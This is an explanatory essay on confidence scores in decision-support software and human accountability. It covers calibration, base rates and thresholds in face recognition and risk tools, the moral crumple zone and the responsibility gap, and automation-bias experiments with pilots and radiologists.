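# Confidence scores in decision support and human accountability

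## What a confidence score says and how it reaches a decision

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, a rating or a ranked list, while the person formally makes the decision. Police forces use such systems to search photo databases for suspects, and probation services use them to sort offenders by risk. Many of these systems also show a confidence score, a number or grade meant to indicate how likely the output is to be right. Researchers, courts and militaries care about these scores because they may change how closely a person checks the output, and perhaps who is blamed if the decision is wrong.

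An operator is the person who receives the software's output and approves, rejects or acts on it. For example, an operator at a benefits agency might open a claim that the software has flagged as possible fraud, with a confidence score of 0.9. The operator can stop the payments now or spend an hour reviewing the file first. Whether 0.9 justifies skipping the review depends on how the software calculated the score and how much harm a wrong flag would do.

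### Where the number comes from

Confidence scores often come from a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual method. The network computes a raw score for each category. A function called softmax then raises the constant *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their sum. Raw scores of 4, 1.5 and 0.5 become 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The results always add up to one, so they look like probabilities, but the calculation does not ensure that the network is right 90% of the time when its score is 0.90.

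Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were too confident. Their explanation was that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still improve its objective by raising its confidence. They recommend temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number fitted on held-out cases. Dividing by two in the example lowers 0.90 to 0.68 and leaves the same category on top. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some improvement, with most models only slightly overconfident on familiar data. Their overconfidence grew as the data moved away from what they had trained on, and those unfamiliar cases are where an operator most needs an accurate score.

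Face recognition software turns each photo into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the resulting similarity scores "cannot be interpreted as likelihoods, probabilities, or a 'percentage match'", because each developer picks its own scale. Some scales run from 0 to 1, some from 0 to 19,000, and one from 0.6 to 0.9. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example using photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gave 6803.72 and another 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. An older algorithm gave 0.562, which was a failed match.

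People read confidence scores as percentages. In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child in a city some 300 miles from his home. The arrest followed a face search that returned what Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports as a "93 percent match", but Dillon was the wrong man. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officers built a case to confirm the match instead of testing it against evidence that would have cleared him. Under guidance from the US Department of Justice and Department of Homeland Security, police should treat a face recognition candidate only as a lead, never as the sole basis for identification or probable cause.

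A third kind of score is a sum of weighted features. Early risk tools in criminal justice added up points for items such as criminal history, and as *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2021) recounts, professional consensus set the weights, without statistical methods. COMPAS itself, a later and statistically built tool that US agencies use to rate offenders, reports a grade from 1 to 10. The developer's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that the grade is a position within a comparison group: someone with a 4 looks less risky than 60% of that group and more risky than 30%. The agency picks the group. An 8 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending, and the same person could get a different grade against a different group. (Journalists have reported a rating from 1 to 100 for Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, and a rating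 on such a scale is not automatically a percentage either.)

Finally, a user can ask a language model how sure it is, and the model generates its answer the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right when it expresses confidence itself. This argument concerns where the stated confidence comes from and doesn't settle how accurate it is.

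### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right at that confidence. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, a system with prediction Ŷ, true answer Y and confidence P̂ is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

For the operator's screen, this comes down to counting.

| Of 100 cases scored 0.9 | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
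| Calibrated system | 90 | 10 |
| Overconfident system | 70 | 30 |

An operator cannot tell the two systems apart in use, but a flag scored 0.9 has a 10% chance of being wrong in the first and a 30% chance in the second. If an hour with the file always uncovers the truth, the expected benefit of checking is the chance that the flag is wrong multiplied by the harm of acting on a wrong flag. Checking is worthwhile whenever that benefit exceeds the value of spending the hour on other work. The benefit is three times as large in the second system. If stopping an honest claimant's payments does enough harm, checking is worthwhile even when the 0.9 is perfectly calibrated.

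Calibration is also a property of many cases together, so it doesn't show the operator which ten of the hundred are wrong. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful either. If 2% of all claims are fraudulent, software that gives every claim a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator decide which file to open.

Measurements of language models show that calibration and competence are only loosely related. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest version of a task that involved predicting a person's age at death, their stated confidence was 34%, while the true chance of being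 right was under 10%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Someone who guesses at random among four options, and honestly says 25% each time, gets 0.1875, and lower is better. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, though the best two came out at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. None of the models in either study is current any more, so the exact figures will have moved. But both studies found large differences between models tested at the same time, which is reason enough to measure calibration for the particular system on the operator's desk.

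### Accuracy, rank and threshold

A confidence score applies to a single case, whereas accuracy is the share of all cases the system gets right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied confidence while holding accuracy constant in an experiment on recognising cities from photos. Their AI was right 70% of the time for every participant, but the confidence shown on the screen averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group.

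Highly accurate software can also produce flags that are mostly wrong. Say the benefits agency runs its software on 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the honest ones unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 180 of the 200 fraudulent claims and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest claims, which is 490. The operators receive 670 flags, of which 180, or about 27%, are correct. A vendor could still truthfully describe the software as over 90% accurate, since it handles 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly, although software that never flagged any claim would be 98% accurate.

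The cause is the base rate, the share of true cases in the population. At a base rate of 20%, the same software would produce 1,800 correct flags and 400 false ones, so about 82% of its flags would be right.

A change in the base rate can also make the score itself inaccurate. Suppose the developer calibrated the fraud score on a test set in which half the claims were fraudulent. In that set, a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1 that a claim was fraudulent. Among the agency's real claimants, the odds of fraud before any evidence are 1 to 49. If the claims don't differ in any other way, the same evidence now gives odds of 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%, but the system still displays 0.9.

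A ranked list orders candidates by the system's score, with or without showing the scores. Grother gives an example with eight candidates whose scores begin 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626. The first two are nearly tied and the third is far behind, but an operator who sees only the ranks cannot know this. Some candidate also always ranks first, even when none is the right person. The National Academies note that criminal investigators usually run face searches without a minimum score, so the software returns the most similar faces whether or not the person is in the database.

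A threshold is the score above which the system passes a case on, flags it or triggers an action. With a threshold of 3.0, only the first of Grother's eight candidates would reach a reviewer. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured the effect of changing the threshold in the software that searches the UK's Police National Database of custody photos. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not.

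| Threshold | Person in the database: misses per 1,000 searches | Person not in the database: searches per 1,000 that returned someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds hardly anyone new and returns a wrong face twelve times as often. Most of the photos were of good quality, so the software may well do worse on grainy street footage. The averages also hide big differences between groups, which make the same score weaker evidence for some people than for others. At 0.80, searches for White women who were not in the database returned a wrong candidate 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% for Black women who were not in it.

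A threshold that looks low can still produce few false alerts. London's Metropolitan Police scans passers-by with live cameras and, like some other police forces, uses a threshold of 0.6. Anyone who read 0.6 as a probability would expect four in ten alerts near that threshold to be wrong. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true.

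### From the model to the approval

Several people make choices about a score before an operator sees it. A developer selects the training data and the scale, and the organisation that runs the system sets the threshold, which Grother's slides treat as a matter of the owner's policy. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) likewise lets the police, as users of live face recognition, decide how to balance missed suspects against false alerts.

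British police chiefs also had to make that choice for searches of custody photos. According to internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the chiefs learned in September 2024 that the database software returned more wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. An operator would have seen longer or shorter lists of candidates without having had any part in the decision.

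Next, someone decides how to display the output. The same output can appear as a probability, a rank, a coloured band, a bare label such as "match", or a set of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate (a conformal prediction set). COMPAS groups its ten grades into three bands, typically low for 1 to 4, moderate for 5 to 7 and high for 8 to 10. With these cutoffs, a 7 is shown as moderate and an 8 as high, though they are only one grade apart.

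In the British custody-photo searches, a trained operator then compares the returned faces with the image from the crime and decides whether any match. An investigating officer makes further checks before the case goes on. Military targeting can follow a similar process. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, sketches a process in which a model gives a certainty for an identification, an analyst weighs it, the military applies a threshold for a strike, and a commander approves. The commentary argues that the analyst and the commander both need to understand how the model reached its certainty, and that they should use other intelligence to corroborate any identification with less than near-100% certainty. This is a demanding standard because people can tell little from a score alone about how the model produced it.

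### What operators do and who answers for it

Scrutiny is the checking an operator does before accepting a system's output. Researchers measure it by the time the operator spends, the information they open or the errors they catch. Reliance means acting on the output, and overreliance means acting on it when it is wrong. Li and colleagues use the term "disuse" for the opposite failure, rejecting output that is right.

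Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It can lead to commission errors, where an operator follows wrong advice, such as stopping payments to one of the 490 honest claimants because the software flagged them. It can also lead to omission errors, where an operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as overlooking one of the 20 unflagged frauds when the evidence is in the file. A high approval rate does not prove automation bias, because an operator who approves nearly every flag may have stopped thinking or may have learned from long experience that this system's flags are good. Telling the two apart requires cases where the system is wrong and the operator had the means to notice.

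Accountability means being required to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. It can exist before anything goes wrong, for example when an agency tells operators they must justify each approval. Blame is a judgment by observers, courts or inquiries that someone is at fault for an outcome. The person accountable may not be the person blamed. For example, a benefits officer may have to answer for every payment stopped, while an inquiry blames the manager who set the threshold.

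## Why a displayed score could change checking and blame

An operator who sees a confidence score has to decide whether to check the output. The earlier benefits example assumed that a check always reveals whether the output is correct. Real checks miss some errors, so the decision depends on four quantities.

### When a check is worth its cost

Call p the chance that the output is right, L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, c the cost of a check, and d the chance that a check catches an error that is there. An operator who accepts the output unchecked faces an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. An operator who checks pays c and still lets errors through with probability 1 − d, so the expected loss is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper course when

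(1 − p) × d × L > c.

If wrongly stopping a benefit payment does £1,000 of harm and a £20 check catches half of all errors, then checking a flagged payment is worth (1 − p) × £500, where p is the probability that the flag is correct. That is more than £20 whenever p is below 0.96. An operator who sees a score of 0.97 and believes it will value the check at only £15, and so should accept the flag without checking.

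Suppose the screen shows 0.97 but flags with that score are right only 85% of the time. The operator reasons the same way and skips a check worth £75. An underconfident score leads the operator to run a check that costs more than it is worth.

| Score shown | Share of flags actually right | Operator's choice | True value of a check | Effect of the choice, per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 97% | Skips the check | £15 | Saves £5 |
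| 0.97 | 85% | Skips the check | £75 | Loses £55 |
| 0.90 | 98% | Checks | £10 | Loses £10 |

A calibrated score helps operators check the flags most likely to be wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 flags are right, each check costs £20 and has a 50% chance of catching an error, and each missed error costs £1,000. Without scores, a check prevents an average loss of £50, so the operator checks every flag. The checks cost £2,000, and the five errors missed on average cost another £5,000. Now suppose a calibrated score marks half the flags 0.99 and half 0.81. The operator checks only the second half, and the total cost falls from £7,000 to £6,250. Missed errors rise slightly, from 5 to 5.25 on average, but the operator does half as many checks.

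A sensible operator would therefore check less when a calibrated score is high, but doing so is harmful when the score is overconfident. Reduced checking, like a high approval rate, does not by itself prove automation bias. Proving it would require showing that an operator skipped a check that was worthwhile given what the operator knew. For example, the operator might have known that the system is right only 85% of the time, or the document contradicting the flag might have been open on the same screen, so that checking would have taken almost no effort.

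In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a review of problems facing military operators, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe the "stopping rules" by which people decide that their current plan is good enough. A commander waiting for another report on enemy movements, for example, has to weigh a clearer picture against the risk of acting late. They suggest that displaying a system's confidence may help operators trust it about as much as it deserves. They also warn that people are poor at reasoning with probabilities, so displaying a number is not a simple fix.

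Operators also learn from experience how reliable a system is. According to research that Cummings and colleagues summarise, trust drops sharply after a first failure and recovers as the system gets things right. But an operator who skips checks sees few failures. Checking 50 flags scored 0.97 would expose seven or eight errors if only 85% were right, and one or two if the score were calibrated. An operator who believes the score and checks none of them learns nothing unless a complaint comes back later, so an overconfident score can go undiscovered for a long time.

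### When a check finds nothing

The value of a check depends heavily on d, the share of errors it catches, which can be close to zero when the operator and the system rely on the same bad data. Suppose the software flags a claimant because an employment record shows undeclared wages, but the record belongs to someone else with the same name. The operator opens the file, finds the same record and approves the flag. If reviews like this catch only 4% of errors, each is worth £6 even when the system is right just 85% of the time. Spending longer on the file won't help much, but phoning the employer might. If the call catches half of all errors, it is worth up to £75. The score doesn't reflect this problem, because the software calculated it assuming the record was correct.

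The share of errors a check catches also affects how much an approval should reassure anyone else. If a flag has an 85% chance of being right and a check that catches half of all errors finds nothing wrong, the chance rises to about 92%. If the check catches only 4% of errors, the chance rises to 85.5%. In both cases, an auditor who opens the file afterwards will see the same entry, which records that a human reviewed and approved the flag.

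A score could also lower d by changing how the operator reads the file. Someone who has just seen 0.97 may take an ambiguous entry as confirmation, when a colleague who had not seen the score would have phoned to check. This would be automation bias in the strict sense. It could happen even if the operator opened every file, so an experiment that only counted opened files would not detect it.

Checks can also cause harm by overturning correct outputs. If 2% of checks on correct flags do this, at £1,000 of harm each time, the score below which checking is worthwhile falls from 0.96 to about 0.92. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 involved an error of this kind. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that a valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. The control room had no direct reading of the coolant level, so the operators inferred it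 from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had correctly started. The operators had alarms and instrument readings but no confidence score.

### Blame on the nearest human

Newspapers blamed the operators. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish argues that this left out the designers of the control room and managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. She calls the operators' position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

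Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback the crew got from the aircraft's systems, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and US certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that once the autopilot had met this standard, the malfunction could only be human.

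A displayed confidence score could shift blame from the software to the operator. If a system is well calibrated, about three in a hundred of the outputs it scores at 0.97 will be wrong. When one of those errors hurts somebody, the software has still performed to specification, so the operator who approved the output seems to be the one who failed.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish offers several reasons. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. The machine had also clearly failed to work as designed. A moral crumple zone is therefore most likely when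 an accident is sudden and public, the operator could see that something was wrong, and the technology worked as designed.

Elish chose these accidents to explain a concept, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often. She also focuses on public perception, mainly in the United States, and a court may reach a different conclusion from a newspaper.

### An operator who feels less responsible

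In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) considers how responsible operators feel before anything goes wrong. An interface can act as what she calls a moral buffer, a layer between people and the consequences of their actions that lets them distance themselves from what they do. She distinguishes this from the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement, in which people switch off their own moral objections in order to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer is an object or process, such as an automated recommendation, that can make disengagement easier, even when the operator intends no wrong.

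Cummings's main civilian example is APACHE, a tool that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, and doctors generally regard it as a good predictor for groups of patients rather than individuals. But if its predictions keep proving accurate, overworked staff may come to treat them as the decision. Cummings gives a hypothetical example of a doctor saying that the computer, not the doctor, decided to turn off life support.

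She supports the idea with two studies. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants were more willing to give what they believed were electric shocks when the victim was out of sight. In a separate interview study, 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Neither study tested whether a recommendation or a confidence score makes operators feel less responsible and therefore check less, so the moral buffer is a plausible hypothesis that still needs such a test.

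The moral buffer and the moral crumple zone can exist in the same system. An operator may feel that the software made the decision, check less as a result, and then take nearly all the blame. This would be particularly bad because the operator would learn they were responsible only when it was too late to act on it.

### Could it be that nobody is to blame?

Elish thinks blame often falls on the wrong person, but some philosophers have argued that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Operators take on responsibility for a machine that works as the manual describes, and manufacturers are responsible when it does not. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because neither party can predict what it will do. If nobody had enough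 control, holding anyone responsible is unjust, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

Matthias gives the example of software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias argues that the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm if everyone knew the machine's limitations beforehand. He also argues in a footnote that statistics do not settle who is responsible for an error, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors.

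The cancer example seems to count against Matthias's argument. Somebody decided how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer missed cancers, and somebody else decided to use the software with that tradeoff. They could have estimated how many patients would get a false alarm, even though they could not have predicted which ones. Many decision-support systems also stop learning before anyone uses them, which makes their error rates easier to measure. Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that change after testing and that no human can supervise.

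Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers three candidates for responsibility:

- **The programmer** is not responsible if the weapon's ability to choose for itself was part of the design. If the maker disclosed that it might attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to those who deploy it.
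- **The commanding officer** accepts a risk by deploying the weapon, much as an officer does when ordering artillery fire. But the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.
- **The machine** cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it. Punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

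Sparrow doubts that a decision-support system escapes the problem just because a human approves each decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses icons to show what nearby objects probably are, including whether they are friendly. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the computer's identification and may have no other way of identifying the objects. Sparrow leaves open whether the pilot is responsible for a wrong identification. In the checking rule, this pilot's d is close to zero.

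Some critics reply that institutions can assign responsibility even when no individual had full control. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already does this. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone could agree in advance to answer for a machine's actions as a condition of holding a prestigious office. Nyholm and Lang similarly propose that people involved with opaque healthcare AI voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. These arrangements would give victims someone to turn to, but they don't show that this person did anything wrong, so they solve the problem of accountability better than that of blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility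 gap is itself defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about misplaced control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, treat the gap as something designers can prevent, and they set two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

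Having a person "in the loop" does not meet this standard by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. That person affects the outcome but may lack the information, options or understanding of the system needed to control it. They add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so courts may struggle to convict an operator who lacked these, even if politicians want someone held responsible. To have meaningful control, an operator who sees a confidence score would at least need to know how often such scores are right, have the time and independent information to check the output, and be free to reject it.

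This reply is convincing for systems that nobody has built yet. For a system already in use without meaningful control, it shifts attention to the people who chose to deploy it that way, who will often be easy to find. For most decision-support systems, the responsibility gap looks more like a failure to decide in advance who is responsible for what than a permanent feature of the technology.

### What a score adds to blame

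A confidence score can serve as an excuse. An operator who stopped an honest claimant's payments can point to the 95% score. The strength of that excuse depends on how much harm a wrong decision does. With the earlier figures, checking a decision scored at 95% is worth £25 and costs £20, so the operator should have checked. If a wrong decision did only £100 of harm, the check would be worth £2.50, and the excuse would be good.

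Excuses can also change how much operators check, because operators may care more about the blame they expect than about the claimant's loss. If an operator dreads being blamed for an error as much as losing £1,000, they will check any flag scored below 0.96, as the agency would want. If everyone accepts the score as an excuse and the expected blame drops to the equivalent of £400, the operator will check only flags scored below 0.90. Flags scored between 0.90 and 0.96 will then go unchecked, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and checking them is worth up to £50 each to the agency and its claimants.

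The same score can also count against the operator as a warning. Someone who approved a flag scored 0.55 will find it hard to explain why, especially if the agency kept a record of what was on the screen. Even a score of 0.95 leaves a one-in-twenty chance of error, and after a disaster an inquiry may conclude that the operator should have taken that chance seriously. Operators who see only a label, such as "fraud", get no such warning, but they also have no score to cite as an excuse.

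Finally, a score can be evidence against whoever set the threshold. Suppose the agency tells its operators to accept every flag scored 0.97 without review, and 10,000 such flags arrive in a year. If the score is calibrated, managers can expect about 300 wrong decisions and have in effect accepted them. If the flags are right only 85% of the time, about 1,500 decisions will be wrong. The managers may not have expected the extra 1,200, but then someone should explain why nobody tested the score. The British police chiefs who went back to a lower face-search threshold made this kind of choice.

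Sparrow's point about disclosure also applies to confidence scores. A vendor that reports an error rate passes some responsibility to the agency, which could then try to pass it on to the operator because the screen shows the chance of error every time. Passing it on is fair only if the operator had the time and the means to act on the score.

### Predictions

Several of these ideas make predictions that evidence can test.

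- **Checking rule:** Operators should check less as the displayed score rises, but more when errors are costlier or checks are cheaper. They should also resume checking once they learn that a score is overconfident. Experiments that change the displayed score while holding accuracy constant can test part of this.
- **Automation bias:** Operators should go on missing errors when a check costs almost nothing and the contrary evidence is in front of them. After seeing a high score, they should also find fewer errors in the files they do open.
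- **Moral buffer:** Operators who receive a recommendation should feel less responsible than operators who decide alone on the same evidence, and should check less for that reason. Telling them beforehand that they must justify their decisions should undo some of the effect.
- **Moral crumple zone:** Observers should blame the operator heavily even when they know that the operator had little chance of catching the error. Studies of mock jurors can test this directly, and the inquiries into the Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 offer a real case.
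- **Score as excuse or warning:** Observers should blame an operator less for following a wrong output scored 95% than for following one scored 55%. If blame is the same in both cases, the score is providing little protection.

The responsibility gap is harder to test because it concerns who deserves blame, and surveys can only show whom people do blame. Evidence can still show how often the gap arises. If inquiries into failed systems repeatedly find someone who knew the error rate and could have changed the threshold, true gaps are rare.

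## Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists working with NASA began to test for automation bias in the 1990s. Airliners had acquired computers that monitored the engines and advised the crew, raising concern that pilots would stop monitoring the engines themselves. The researchers sat people at a simulated cockpit with an automated aid that was usually right, and made the aid fail a few times.

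### Simulated cockpits

The best-known of these experiments is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that displayed messages about these events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

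Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce. Students without an aid missed 3% of the same events, so boredom or a hard task can't explain the difference. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

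Few of the students thought the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to have followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. This fits Cummings's idea of a moral buffer. But the students filled in the questionnaire after the task, and someone who has just followed several wrong instructions may find it comfortable to say that the aid was in charge.

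Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Beforehand, the researchers reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the alerting system displayed a false fire message, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

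The pilots were also likely to remember cues that had never appeared, if they would have expected to see them. This matters for accountability as well as safety, because an operator who is asked in an inquiry what they checked before acting may be honestly mistaken.

### Failing to look

Someone who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and trusted the computer more. Skitka tried to distinguish these two explanations with three written scenarios, which a total of 200 students answered. In one, the student was the pilot of a damaged aircraft. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The student had to choose which engine to shut down. Each question gave the reliability of both the computer and the gauges as a percentage, ranging from 50% to at least 90%.

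Under these conditions the bias disappeared. Students mostly chose the source with the higher percentage, and they had no significant preference when the two were equal. In the other scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, they tended to choose whichever source recommended action, whether that was the computer or the gauges. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges before acting. But the scenarios made looking much easier, because students had no joystick to attend to and the contradiction was stated in the question.

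*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the earlier experiments and develops a general account of automation bias. It argues that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works, and that attention is central to both. An operator with several tasks moves attention away from the automated one. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the operator comes to see monitoring as unnecessary and does even less of it. A visible failure can break this cycle, but such failures are rare in a reliable system.

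An operator can also look at the right information without taking it in. In some of the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, participants accepted an incorrect automated diagnosis even though they had opened all the information they needed to recognize the error.

Breast cancer screening provides similar evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The radiologists also fixated less often and for less time in those cases, so at least some of the harm came from looking less.

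Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The results with pilots support the claim about experts, but the claim about training is a little too strong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 144 students do the cockpit task alone or in pairs, with different kinds of training. Skitka reports that students with ordinary training followed 64% of the wrong instructions. Those told they must verify every message followed 55%, which was not a significant improvement. Those taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 43%.

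Training about the bias itself helped, but students who had just been warned about this mistake still made it four times in ten. The training did not reduce omission errors. Neither working with a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages affected either kind of error. Adding a second reviewer or an on-screen reminder may therefore not solve an organisation's problem.

### What people had to answer for

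If people check less because they feel less responsible, holding them accountable should restore some of the checking. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with students on a simulated flight task. Some students were accountable for their overall performance, others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response speed or how well they tracked the target, and a comparison group was accountable for none of these. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors.

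This makes sense if the problem is attention. Someone who expects to have to explain slow responses has no extra reason to look at the gauges, and may have a reason not to, because checking takes time. If the same is true in a benefits agency, holding staff accountable for how many files they close will not help them catch wrong flags, even though the agency could describe them as fully accountable.

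Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attribute omission errors in the student experiment to a lapse in vigilance, but commission errors partly to a belief that the automated aid had better judgement. Making people look at the evidence may therefore prevent only some of the commission errors, which also complicates the conclusion from the written scenarios.

The effect of accountability was less clear in pilots. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable and found no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported the same pattern in students and commercial pilots.

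Accountability may have to be felt before it has an effect. But the researchers found this link among the pilots by looking back through the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also already know that they answer for their aircraft, so an experimenter's instructions may add little to the accountability they feel.

Accountability may matter most when the aid is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, except among students who were held accountable.

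### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

By the 2020s, researchers were telling participants that the aid was AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

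Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that radiologists at every level of experience did worse at assessing mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and that even the most experienced did much worse.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
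| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

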